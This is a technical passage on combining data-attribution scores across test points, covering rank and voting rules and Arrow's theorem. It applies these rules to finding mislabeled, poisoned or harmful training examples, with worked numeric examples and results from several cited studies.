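The threshold $\tau_j$ might mark the top 20 percent of column j. *ICONS* averages the scores within each task, then applies this rule to whole tasks. If only the top two examples in each column get a vote, A gets three, D gets two, and B, C and E get one each. First and second place count equally, and C's score of 30 counts as one vote, just as D's score of 2 at t2 does.

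Nayak and colleagues describe a closely related rule, KNN-Uniform, which gives equal weight to the K nearest training examples of each test point and adds up the weights. Unlike KNN-Uniform and the earlier rules, a variant called KNN-KDE gives less weight to examples in crowded regions, so near-copies in a cluster don't each get full weight.

**Joint thresholds** combine the average score with the average rank. Humane and colleagues remove an example only if it falls past a cutoff on both, so that a few test points with very large scores can't determine the outcome alone. In the example, B and E are the lowest two by both average score and average rank, so the rule would remove them. At the other end, C and D have the highest average scores, but A and D have the best average ranks, so only D is in the top two on both.

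The result is an unordered set whose size is hard to control. Two cutoffs at 20 percent can select anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of the data, so removing a fixed share requires looser cutoffs and some trial and error.

### Selecting examples in turns

**Greedy round-robin** goes through the test points in a fixed order, takes the highest-scoring example still available for each, and starts over until it has filled the budget. With the order t1, t2, t3, t4, it takes B for t1, A for t2, E for t3 and C for t4, and then D.

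With a budget of two, round-robin picks B and A, while the average picks C and D. If effects add up, C and D lower the losses on t1 through t4 by 1, 2, 1 and 50, and B and A lower them by 12, 2, 2 and 5. C and D have the larger total, 54 against 21, but 50 of the 54 is on t4. Round-robin includes the best example for t1, but B and A lower the loss on t4 by 45 less than C and D do.

Taking equal turns doesn't guarantee that the test points benefit equally, though. A and D, the top two by rank sum, would lower the losses by 4, 5, 4 and 25, for a total of 38. They do better than B and A at three of the four test points.

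The order of the turns matters when the budget is small. Starting with t4 and then t1 would select C and B. If the budget is smaller than the number of test points, some test points never get a turn, so it makes sense to shuffle them or use a budget that is a multiple of their number. A larger budget can also add examples that do harm at most test points. The third pick is E because it has the highest score at t3, and the procedure cannot account for E raising the losses at the other three test points.

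Round-robin and best rank are similar, but they differ when test points share a top example. Suppose the same example ranks first for both t1 and t2. Round-robin adds it on t1's turn, then adds t2's next-ranked example on t2's first turn. Best rank adds the second-ranked examples for t1 and t2 only after the top examples for all other test points.

Round-robin spreads a selection well over the test points. *DeGMatch* (2026) compares three rules for choosing 30,000 candidates by text similarity, which produces the same kind of matrix as attribution scores. Of the 1,000 candidates nearest to the target example with the worst coverage, round-robin kept 893, the maximum kept 96 and the average kept 40.

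Dai and colleagues replace the fixed turns with a rule that looks for gaps in the selection. BIDS, their method, first converts the columns to z-scores. At each step it compares every remaining example with the average of those already in the selected set T and takes the one with the largest improvement at any single test point:

$$\Delta_i = \max_j \Big( A_{ij} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k\in T} A_{kj} \Big).$$

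In the example, the average of the empty set counts as zero, so BIDS first selects B, whose z-score of 1.51 at t1 is the highest in the matrix. B's z-score at t3 is −1.16. E's is 1.25, an improvement of 2.41, while A's largest improvement is 1.93. BIDS therefore selects E second, even though E comes last under most other rules. With thousands of candidates, there will often be an example that helps t3 as much without hurting the other test points, but the formula doesn't score it higher, because it counts only the largest gain.

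### Which rules survive rescaling

Suppose someone divides all the scores at t4 by 10, for instance by switching from the total loss of a ten-token answer to the loss per token. This changes the unit for one test point but not the content of the data. The average then gives the order A, B, D, C, E. The maximum puts B first, E second, A and C tied for third, and D last.

| Rule | Order in the example | Same order after rescaling a column? |
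|---|---|---|
| Average | C D A B E | no |
| Maximum | C D B A E | no |
| Sum of squares | C D E B A | no |
| Average z-score | A D C B E | yes |
| Rank sum | A D C B E | yes |
| Best rank | A, B, C, E tied, then D | yes |
| Positional vote, k = 2 | A, D tied, then C B E | yes |
| Threshold vote, top two | A, D, then B, C, E tied | yes |
| Joint thresholds | no full order | only the cutoff on ranks |
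| Round-robin from t1 | B A E C D | yes |
| BIDS | B and E for a budget of two | yes |

The last column assumes multiplication by a positive number and, for threshold votes, a cutoff that is a percentage of the column. The rules based on ranks also give the same final ranking after any other change that keeps the order within a column, such as cubing each score, but z-scores can give a different one. Adding a constant to a column can change the final ranking only under the maximum and the sum of squares.

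### What ranks discard

Combining ranks is an old problem in the theory of elections. If test points are voters and training examples are candidates, the rank sum is the method that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed to the French Academy of Sciences in the eighteenth century. The rank sum ignores how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. It also ignores the sign of the attribution scores, so even when every training example is harmful for a test point, one of them still ranks first.

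Another way to use the ranks is to compare the examples two at a time. In the five-example matrix, A beats each of the others at three of the four test points, D beats C, B and E by the same margin, and so on, which again gives the order A, D, C, B, E. Pairwise comparison can also disagree with the rank sum. Suppose three test points rank the examples X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. X beats Y at three of the five test points, but Y has the lower rank sum, 8 to X's 9, so Y ranks first by that method. Pairwise comparison can also fail to produce an order. If one test point ranks the examples X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one.

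The rank sum always produces an order, but the order of two examples can depend on which others are in the pool. If we add three near-copies to the matrix, each with scores of about (−2, −2, −2, 10), they rank between D and A at t4 and below both at the other test points. A's rank sum rises from 8 to 11, while D's stays at 10, so D overtakes A although neither example's scores have changed. Web data contains many near-copies, so removing duplicates before ranking could easily change the order of examples that have no duplicates.

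Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method based on rankings can avoid all such problems. In its usual modern form, his theorem covers every rule that takes the voters' rankings of three or more candidates, whatever they are, and always returns a combined ranking. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If every test point puts one example above another, the combined ranking does too.
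- The combined order of two examples depends only on how the test points order those two.
- There is no single test point whose order always prevails.

The rank sum, the best rank and the positional vote all fail the second condition. The positional vote can also fail the first, because two examples that are never in the bottom k tie at zero votes even if one is better at every test point.

The average meets all three conditions because it uses the size of the scores, and Arrow's theorem covers only rules that ignore size. But the average needs a unit of score to mean the same thing at every test point. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using sizes doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result if each voter's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Z-scores illustrate this. They use sizes and remove the units, but the mean and standard deviation of a column depend on every training example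 in it, so adding examples can again reverse the order of two others.

Because attribution scores have a meaningful zero, another option is to count the test points that each example helps. This gives 4 for A and D and 1 for each of the others. Rescaling the scores or adding examples to the pool doesn't change these counts. But the counts ignore the size of the scores, and many examples tie unless there are a lot of test points.

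### Row normalization

None of the rules so far corrects for a training example whose scores are large for every test point because its gradient is large. Row normalization divides all the scores in a training example's row by one number, typically a measure of how strongly that example affects the model overall. Unlike column normalization, this can change the order of training examples within a column, because each row has its own divisor.

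Gradient cosine normalizes both columns and rows, dividing each column by the length of its test gradient and each row by the length of its training gradient. *Adaptive Data Selection for Text Classification* (2025) points out that with a single target gradient, dividing by its length leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the training gradient's length matters. With several test points, the lengths of the test gradients matter too, because dividing by them changes each test point's weight in the average. *ICONS* uses cosine because short texts tend to have longer gradients, so the plain dot product would favor them.

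*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) extends the idea to influence functions. The same few outliers and mislabeled examples had ranked as most influential for many different test inputs, so they explained individual predictions poorly. RelatIF therefore looks for the training example that has the largest effect on a test point for a given amount of change to the model.

The derivation is short. Changing the weight of example i by ε moves the parameters by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g_i$ and changes the test loss by $-\varepsilon A_{ij}$. If the parameters may move a distance of at most δ, the largest allowed ε is $\delta/\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$. The largest possible change in test loss is then δ times the absolute value of

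$$\frac{A_{ij}}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert}.$$

This is one form of "relative influence". Without the Hessian, it is the gradient cosine apart from the length of the test gradient.

The other form limits the change in the model's losses instead of its parameters. It applies to models trained by maximum likelihood, such as classifiers with the usual cross-entropy loss. Changing the weight of example i by ε changes the loss at any point by ε times the score there, so the average squared change is ε² times the average squared score. If the labels come from the model's own predicted probabilities, that average squared score equals the example's self-influence, $A_{ii} = g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i$, with the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian. The result is

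$$\frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{A_{ii}}}.$$

The square root of an example's self-influence is roughly the typical size of the scores in its row. Ranking by sum of squares and ranking by self-influence should therefore give similar results when the test points resemble the training data and the model predicts them well.

The worked example has no gradients, but dividing each row by the root mean square of its own scores imitates this second form. The divisors are 3.6 for A, 4.6 for B, 15.0 for C, 10.1 for D and 6.1 for E. Before the division, E led at t3 with 4 to A's 3. After it, A has 0.83 and E has 0.66, so A ranks first there and E no longer leads at any test point. Averaging the new scores gives the ranking A, D, C, B, E. C drops to third because its large score at t4 also gives it the largest divisor.

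Barshan and colleagues found that relative influence picked more varied and more typical examples than ordinary influence functions did. For an image classifier, they listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. With ordinary influence functions, the lists contained 4,869 different images, and the model gave the correct labels of those images an average probability of 0.51. With relative influence, the lists contained about 26,430 different images, and the average probability was 0.93.

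Calculating the divisors directly takes considerable computation because it requires an inverse-Hessian product for every training example, not just for every test point. Barshan and colleagues use approximations for larger models.

Whether to normalize rows depends on what the ranking is for. Dividing by the size of the gradient corrects for an outlier's large gradient directly, while switching to ranks only limits its effect. But a large gradient often means a high loss, and a high loss is one of the best signs of a wrong label. Barshan and colleagues acknowledge that high-loss examples may be what someone debugging a model wants to see. Row normalization would push the most likely errors down that person's list.

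## Finding mislabeled examples

Attribution scores can help find mislabeled training examples in two ways. The first uses self-influence, which is each training example's score on itself. It needs no test points, so there are no scores to combine, and the examples with the highest self-influence are the most likely to be mislabeled. The second method scores every training example on validation points with trusted labels, then combines each example's scores into one. The examples with the lowest combined scores are then the most likely to be mislabeled.

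Self-influence picks out examples that the model could only learn by memorizing them, while validation scores pick out examples that make other predictions worse. A typical mislabeled example fits both descriptions, but some mislabeled examples fit only one, as do some correctly labeled examples.

### Self-influence

Under leave-one-out, self-influence is

$$A_{ii} = L(z_i;\hat\theta_{-i}) - L(z_i;\hat\theta),$$

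the loss on example i when the model hasn't trained on it, minus the loss when it has. Take a photo of a cat with the label "dog". A model trained on the other photos expects "cat", so its loss on the wrong label is high. A model that has trained on this photo may have memorized "dog", which brings the loss close to zero. For an ordinary cat photo with the right label, both losses are low and the difference is small.

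If a network fits its whole training set, its final training loss is near zero for every example and does little to show which labels are wrong. Self-influence is then almost the same as held-out loss. A simple model that can't memorize individual examples keeps a high training loss on wrong labels, so self-influence adds less information beyond the training loss.

Retraining can directly measure the effect of training on an example, without a separate run for each one. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes a method by Feldman and Zhang that trains many models on random subsets of the data, then compares the models trained with each example to those trained without it. With 100 models, each trained on 70 percent of the data, about 30 would leave out any given example.

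Gradient methods need only the original training run. TracIn's self-influence is the squared length of the example's gradient, summed over checkpoints and weighted by the learning rate. For influence functions it is $g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i$, which has an informative form in logistic regression with two classes. If $x_i$ is the input and $e_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the label the example does *not* have, then

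$$A_{ii} = e_i^2\; x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i .$$

If the model gives an email's true label a probability of 0.9, $e_i$ is 0.1 when the email is labeled correctly and 0.9 when it is mislabeled. Flipping the label therefore multiplies self-influence by 81 if the model stays the same. Training loss depends only on $e_i$, but self-influence also depends on $x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$, which is large for unusual inputs, where few other examples constrain the model.

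Koh and Liang tested this on spam detection. They flipped a random 10 percent of the labels in a set of 4,147 training emails and trained a logistic regression model on word counts. They then simulated a person who checks emails in ranked order and corrects any flipped label. Over 40 repeats with different flips, ranking by self-influence found the errors faster than ranking by highest training loss, and random order was slowest. They used self-influence because they assumed the person had no access to test data.

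Garima and colleagues made the errors harder to spot. They trained an image classifier on correct labels from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They then replaced the labels of 10 percent of the training images with the wrong class to which this classifier assigned the highest probability. A network trained on the altered data reached 99.6 percent training accuracy, so it had memorized nearly all the wrong labels. Test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 87.0 percent.

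Ranking by TracIn self-influence put more than 80 percent of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the list. Influence functions and representer points, two other attribution methods, each put less than half there. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so checking the first 10,000 in TracIn's order would find over 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels.

Part of TracIn's advantage probably comes from its use of earlier checkpoints. By the end of training, a memorized example has almost no loss and so almost no gradient. The mislabeled examples near the top of the ranking also vary by checkpoint. The 30th gave more deer and frogs and the 150th gave more trucks, so an audit based on one checkpoint could miss many of the mislabeled examples in a class.

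Brophy and colleagues adapted TracIn and representer points to gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. They compared eight attribution methods on 22 datasets. Their results suggest that leave-one-out is a risky way to audit tree models, because removing a single example can change the structure of the trees, and leave-one-out did poorly at finding the most influential *set* of examples for a prediction. Methods that hold the tree structure fixed did better.

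They also caution that the examples with the largest effect when removed may not have the largest effect when relabeled, which matters to someone who plans to correct labels. Another option is to give suspect examples less weight. Brophy and colleagues describe work on medical images in which Braun and colleagues did this automatically for training images with outlying influence scores, and the resulting models were more accurate and more robust.

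### Validation scores, and where they disagree with self-influence

In the same logistic regression model, with labels written as +1 and −1, the score of training example i on validation point j is

$$A_{ij} = y_i\,y_j\;e_i\,e_j\;x_j^\top H^{-1} x_i .$$

Flipping the training label changes the sign of $y_i$ and, in the email example, raises $e_i$ from 0.1 to 0.9. The email's scores all change sign and become nine times as large, so an email that helped similar validation emails a little now hurts them much more than it helped.

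The table below applies both formulas to a few cases. In the ordinary group, the model gives the true label a probability of 0.9. In the other group, most training labels are wrong in the same way, so the model has learned the error and gives the true label a probability of only 0.1. The input factor is 1 within each group. The atypical example has a factor of 5, a probability of 0.5 for its correct label, and no similar validation points.

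| Training example | Self-influence | Score on a validation point with the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group, wrong label | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| Ordinary group, correct label | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| Mostly mislabeled group, wrong label | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Mostly mislabeled group, correct label | 0.81 | +0.81 |
| Atypical, correct label | 1.25 | about 0 |

Self-influence can rank an atypical but correctly labeled example above a mislabeled one, because the model has to memorize both. Koh and Liang found a case of this in a classifier for dogs and fish. One training image showed a dog and a fish together, and the model gave its label a probability of 77 percent, while the next lowest probability for a training image was 90 percent. The image's high loss made it highly influential. When examples are scored by their influence on trusted validation points instead, an atypical example scores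 near zero if no validation point resembles it, and usually above zero if one does.

Validation scores also produce false alarms when a small group in the training data is unrepresentative. Koh and Liang built such a case from hospital records. Of the 24 children under ten in their training data, only 3 had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving 3 readmitted children out of 4, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of those test children, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient, and the three readmitted ones had strongly negative scores. A label audit based on such test points would flag those three records even though their labels are correct.

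When labeling errors are systematic, self-influence flags the correct labels instead of the wrong ones. Suppose an annotator misread the instructions and labeled every sarcastic review as positive. Hundreds of examples share the same error, so the model can learn it without memorizing any one of them, and removing one changes almost nothing. The few sarcastic reviews with correct labels are the exceptions, so self-influence flags them. Influence on trusted validation points has the right sign, but only if those points include sarcastic reviews.

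Wrong labels in the validation set reverse the signs in their columns. In the ordinary group, a mislabeled training example scores +0.81 on a validation point with the same wrong label, and a correctly labeled example scores −0.09 on that point. If 10 percent of the validation labels are wrong, the mislabeled example's average score is 0.9 × (−0.09) + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0. Its correctly labeled neighbor also averages 0, so the average score can't distinguish the two.

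This could easily happen in practice, because a model trained on data with 10 percent wrong labels tends to give the true label a probability of about 0.9, exactly the value at which a validation set with the same error rate cancels out. Rank-based rules work better here, since the mislabeled example still ranks below its neighbor in nine columns out of ten. Dropping the validation points that the model gets wrong also helps, but in the sarcasm example it would remove the trusted points that expose the error.

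### Voting, ranking and averaging on GLUE

Vitel and Chhabra (ICLR 2026) compared the average with the rank sum and the positional vote on eight datasets from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. They used up to 4,500 training, 500 validation and 500 test examples from each dataset. They flipped 20 percent of the training labels at random in the binary tasks. They reduced the other two tasks to two classes each and added noise in a similar way.

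They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After ten epochs, they took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and computed scores with single-checkpoint TracIn, gradient cosine and DataInf, plus two TracIn variants for word embeddings. They did this separately for the embeddings, four blocks of attention layers and the classification head (the final part, which outputs the label). They then deleted the lowest-scoring 30 percent of the training data and retrained, with ten random seeds per configuration.

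The "Random" baseline deletes 30 percent of the examples at random. The "Full" baseline deletes every mislabeled example, plus a random set of correctly labeled ones equal to 10 percent of the data. Deleting 30 percent of the 4,500 examples removes 1,350, but only 900 are mislabeled, so even a perfect ranking would delete 450 correctly labeled examples. Random deletion would leave about 630 mislabeled examples among the remaining 3,150.

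The table gives win rates on Mistral 7B. A configuration's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against the other configurations on the same dataset with the same seed.

| Scores | Average | Rank sum | Positional vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, classification head | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TracIn, all layers | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| DataInf, first block | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| DataInf, second block | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
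| Cosine, second block | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Cosine, all layers | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Random deletion has a win rate of 0.43, and Full has 0.96. Vitel and Chhabra also sort the configurations into tiers. TracIn on the classification head moves from the 12th tier under averaging to the 1st under voting, where there are ten other configurations. Every voting configuration that uses TracIn, its variants or DataInf is in the top two tiers, and no configuration that uses a different aggregation rule is in either tier.

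The differences in accuracy are also large. For TracIn on the classification head, mean accuracy over the eight tasks is 70.2 percent with the average, 70.6 with the rank sum and 77.7 with the vote, compared with 73.6 for random deletion and 81.9 for Full. The average therefore did worse than random deletion, while voting on the same model's scores closed about half the gap between random deletion and Full, which uses perfect knowledge of the errors.

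Voting also makes the choice of layers less important. Depending on which part of Mistral 7B is used, TracIn's win rate ranges from 0.27 to 0.59 with averaging and from 0.73 to 0.83 with voting. This is useful because gradients for the classification head alone take much less computation and memory than gradients for the whole network.

The results are less consistent on the other models. On RoBERTa-Large, voting moves TracIn on the classification head from the 10th tier to the 2nd. However, the top tier includes configurations with all three rules, and voting lowers accuracy on the CoLA grammar task.

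On Llama-3.2 1B, no averaged configuration beats random deletion. The closest is DataInf on the second block, with a win rate of 0.63 against 0.64 for random deletion. The rank sum reaches 0.65 with cosine scores, which is effectively a tie. Attribution clearly helps on some tasks, but random deletion does better on CoLA and on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing.

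Histograms of the averaged scores suggest one reason. Many mislabeled examples had low scores, as expected, but others were near the top, especially with TracIn, so they would have stayed in the training data. Vitel and Chhabra suspect the cause is Llama's smaller number of layers, but one model isn't enough to establish that.

#### How many votes

On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, Vitel and Chhabra tried values of k from 10 to 100 in the positional vote. TracIn and DataInf found more mislabeled examples with k between 10 and 50 than with larger values. Cosine scores did worst near 50 and improved above that. The vote approaches the rank sum as k grows, so this improvement fits the Mistral results, where cosine did better with the rank sum than with the vote.

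It isn't clear what these values count. The appendix gives k = 30 for the main runs and calls it the "filtering threshold", while the main text sets k to the number of examples to delete, which would be 1,350 out of 4,500. The two agree if 30 means 30 percent of the training examples. If it is a number of votes, each validation point votes against fewer than 1 percent of them. Anyone reusing the setting should check the published code or try both. With a very small k, it also makes sense to count the examples that receive any votes, because if there are fewer of these than examples to delete, the remaining deletions are chosen from examples tied at zero votes.

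#### Noise detection rate

The noise detection rate is the share of all mislabeled examples that fall in the bottom 30 percent of the ranking. A random ranking would place about 30 percent of them there. Vitel and Chhabra proposed this rate as a substitute for retraining, so they measured its rank correlation with final test accuracy. Each table cell lists results for RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, in that order.

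| Scores | Average | Rank sum | Positional vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 |
| DataInf | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Cosine | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.4 |

At 0.8 or 0.9, the noise detection rate is good enough to discard weak configurations before retraining the rest, but at 0.4 it isn't. One reason for the gap is that the rate ignores which correct examples get deleted, and losing 450 redundant examples does less damage than losing 450 informative ones. The rate is the more relevant result for someone who checks labels by hand, since a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking it.

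### What explains the gain from voting

The voting and averaging methods compared here differ in three ways: how they combine validation points, how they combine layers, and whether they count misclassified validation points. The gain may therefore not come from how voting combines validation points. Vitel and Chhabra report no experiment that changes only one of the three, but some of their results help separate the effects.

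The most useful results are in an appendix on Llama-3.2 1B, where the training data is scored with a single LoRA matrix from one attention layer. With one layer, the aggregator combines scores only across validation points. The table gives each configuration's average rank out of 20, where lower is better.

| Scores from one matrix | Average | Rank sum | Positional vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, layer 8 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
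| Cosine, layer 9 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| DataInf, layer 8 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| DataInf, layer 9 | 13.1 | 12.8 | 9.8 |
| TracIn, layer 8 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| TracIn, layer 9 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 10.6 |

Voting beats the average in all six rows, so it can help even when layers aren't combined. Dropping the misclassified validation points doesn't seem to be enough to produce the gain, because the rank sum drops the same points and does about as well as the average. TracIn on Mistral's classification head shows the same pattern, with a small gain from the rank sum and a large one from the vote.

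This is suggestive but not conclusive, because dropping the mispredicted validation points could help while switching to ranks hurts, and the two effects could cancel in the rank sum. Two more runs would separate the effects, one that averages over only the correctly predicted validation points and one that takes a vote over all validation points.

Random deletion has an average rank of 9.4 in this test, and only the two cosine configurations with voting beat it significantly. Vitel and Chhabra chose the matrices by noise detection rate, which requires knowing which labels were flipped, so an ordinary user couldn't make the same choice. This makes the win over random deletion more doubtful than the comparison between rules, since all three rules use the same matrices.

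Another possible explanation, which would link the two ways of finding errors, is that an example with a large gradient tends to have extreme scores in both directions. Suppose scores in each column are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and the standard deviation is 1 for most examples but 3 for one. That example has no effect on average, and its average rank is in the middle. But it falls in the bottom 1 percent of a column about 22 percent of the time, so with a small k it collects far more votes than a typical example.

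Mislabeled examples usually have large gradients, so the vote may partly be measuring gradient size, as self-influence does. This would explain why small values of k worked best for TracIn and DataInf, and why voting hurt cosine scores on Mistral, since cosine removes the length of the gradient. Gradient size doesn't explain the single-matrix results on Llama, where cosine scores gained the most from voting.

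The study's only baselines are Random and Full, so it does not show whether voting over 500 labeled validation points finds more errors than self-influence or training loss, which need no validation points. Ranking the same data by those two methods would test this directly.

### A procedure for checking labels

The experiments above used artificial errors in 10 or 20 percent of the labels. Real datasets may have far fewer, and then most of the examples flagged as mislabeled will have correct labels. If 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong and half of those are among the first 500 flagged, four out of five flagged examples will be correctly labeled. Checking those 500 would still find ten times as many errors, on average, as checking 500 at random.

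Since the best rule varied by model and attribution method, it is safer to test several on the data in question:

1. Check the labels of a few hundred validation examples by hand, and make sure that they cover every group where the annotators might have made a systematic mistake. Set aside a separate test set if you plan to delete data.
2. Make a copy of the training set and flip about 2 percent of its labels, keeping a record of which ones. Random flips are the easiest to find, so also use plausible confusions, as Garima and colleagues did, and mislabel most of one small group in the same way.
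3. Train on the copy and save several checkpoints, including the one with the lowest validation loss.
4. Rank the training data by loss, by self-influence summed over checkpoints, and by validation scores. For the validation scores, keep the full matrix for the classification head or another small part of the network, and try the average, the rank sum and the positional vote with several values of k. Run the vote with and without the misclassified validation points.
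5. Count how many of the planted errors each ranking puts within the number of examples you have time to check. Don't count other suspects as false alarms yet, because some may be real errors. Look at the results for each type of planted error too, since a ranking that finds random flips may miss the mislabeled group.
6. Restore the planted labels, retrain, and recompute the best ranking. If two rankings found different types of error, take suspects from both.
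7. Check the suspects in batches, without showing the reviewer the current label, and correct the ones that are wrong. Include some randomly chosen examples in each batch. Stop when the suspects contain errors no more often than the random examples do.

If there is too much data to check by hand, one can delete the suspected examples, retrain with several seeds, and compare the results on the separate test set with those from deleting the same number of random examples. On Llama-3.2 1B, that comparison would have ruled out every averaged configuration.

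## Finding harmful, poisoned or counterproductive examples

Reading an example is usually enough to tell whether its label is wrong, but harmful training data is harder to recognize. A friendly answer may contain one slanted sentence, and a correct math solution can still make a model worse at math. People therefore collect outputs that the model shouldn't produce, use them as test points, and look for the training examples that made those outputs more likely.

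The choice of test point can reverse the direction of the ranking. If the test point is a harmful answer, the training examples responsible for it have the highest scores, because a lower loss makes that answer more likely. The same examples have the lowest scores if the test point is the refusal that the model should have given.

### Choosing the test points

Averaging over a broad test set can hide a training example that affects only a few prompts. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts with good answers, and a poisoned example scores −2 on the ten prompts about one politician and zero on the rest. Its average is −0.02, so it looks less harmful than a low-quality but unpoisoned example that scores −0.05 on every prompt. Averaging over only the ten relevant prompts gives −2 and −0.05, which makes the poisoned example easy to find. Ranking training examples by their lowest score on any prompt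 would also find it in the full set, but would pick up noise from the other 990 prompts.

Averaging also dilutes attribution scores when several separate causes produce the behavior. If each of five groups of poisoned examples affects a different fifth of the test points, averaging over all the test points divides each group's scores by five. Ranking the training data separately for each group of test points avoids this.

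Long outputs cause a similar problem within a single test point. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, argue that a long harmful answer consists mostly of ordinary words, whose combined gradients outweigh the stronger gradients of the few harmful ones. For long answers, they therefore use known unsafe training examples as test points instead of the model's outputs. To find these examples, a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, flags fewer than 200 candidates in the training set, and people discard the false alarms. For short outputs, as in their test for gender bias, they use the model's outputs as test points.

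In one test by Pan and colleagues, the training set has 97 unsafe conversations among 41,573 benign ones, plus 127 examples with unsafe prompts but safe responses. The unsafe share is about 0.23 percent, although the paper gives it as below 0.025 percent. Pan and colleagues add up the test gradients and take the cosine between the sum and each training gradient. This is close to an average, except that test points with large gradients count more. They don't compare it with another way of combining test points. They report detection up to 7.5 percent better than existing approaches for unsafe data and 44.1 percent better for gender bias, as well as safer models after retraining.

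The confirmed unsafe examples are also in the training set, and each will score highly against a target that includes its own gradient. Under the paper's definitions of precision and recall, finding these examples again counts as a success. A stricter test would count only unsafe examples that the reviewers had not already found.

### Adding acceptable outputs for contrast

A harmless training example can score highly for a harmful answer because the two share a format. Training on any numbered list of steps makes other numbered lists more likely, including harmful ones. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows what may be a case of this. When the test point was a step-by-step answer about insider trading, two attribution methods ranked an explanation of linear regression as the most influential training example, and a third ranked tips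 for recycling paper first.

A contrast set of acceptable outputs can cancel what harmful and harmless answers have in common. If B is the set of unwanted outputs and G the set of acceptable ones, the contrast score of training example i is

$$C_i = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B} A_{ij} - \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j\in G} A_{ij}.$$

Suppose the test points are harmful answers and the contrast set consists of refusals to the same prompts:

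| Training example | Average on harmful answers | Average on refusals | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 4 | −3 | 7 |
| Refusal of a harmful prompt | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Harmless how-to guide | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Without the contrast set, the how-to guide ranks first. The refusal also has a positive score, perhaps because it shares a topic with the harmful answers. A low cutoff would therefore delete it, even though it makes the model safer. With the contrast set, the harmful answer ranks first and the refusal last. The guide still scores 4, because refusals don't look like guides. Adding harmless guides to the contrast set would lower the guide's score further.

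For influence functions and TracIn, the contrast score takes little more compute than an average. The method subtracts the mean gradient of G from the mean gradient of B and scores every training example against the resulting vector. Using the same prompts in both sets also reduces noise. The difference between two unrelated averages is noisier than either one, but when the prompts match, much of the noise is shared and cancels.

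This reasoning is the main support for using contrast sets. A direct test would rank the same training data with and without the contrast set, then compare how many known bad examples appear near the top of each ranking.

### Examples that hurt math reasoning

Humane and colleagues come close to using a contrast set. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a small, curated set of worked math solutions, and compared the model's answers to the MATH500 questions before and after. The answers that fine-tuning fixed and those it broke form an imperfect contrast because they come from different questions, which may also differ in topic or difficulty.

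The test points were the answers that the fine-tuned model actually gave, so a high score on the broken set means that an example pushes the model toward its wrong answers. Humane and colleagues tried three pruning rules, all based on their joint thresholds for average score and average rank:

- "Correct" removes examples in the bottom 20 percent for the answers that fine-tuning fixed.
- "Incorrect" removes examples in the top 10 percent for the answers that it broke.
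- "Combined" removes the 10 percent that meet both conditions.

The baselines were random removal, Mid-PPL (which keeps examples that are neither very easy nor very hard for the original model to predict) and RDS+ (which keeps examples whose internal representations resemble those of the validation questions). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts per question. GPQA tests science and the other benchmarks test math.

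| Pruning rule | Data kept | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 90% | 81.1 | 8.8 | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| Incorrect | 90% | 78.8 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 14.4 |
| Correct | 80% | 79.2 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 15.0 |
| RDS+ | 90% | 80.2 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 15.5 |
| Mid-PPL | 90% | 80.5 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Random | 90% | 78.4 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| No pruning | 100% | 77.2 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 12.0 |

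Combined is best or tied for best in every column, but the margins are small. On AMC23, which has 40 questions, Combined's lead over random pruning is two more correct answers in 320 attempts. Each row comes from a single training run. Random pruning beat no pruning on all four benchmarks, so either LIMO has more data than this model needs or results vary by a few points from run to run.

The results for the other two rules support using both sets of questions. Incorrect did about as well as random removal overall, so ranking examples by their push toward wrong answers was not enough by itself. Correct did worse on every benchmark except GSM8K.

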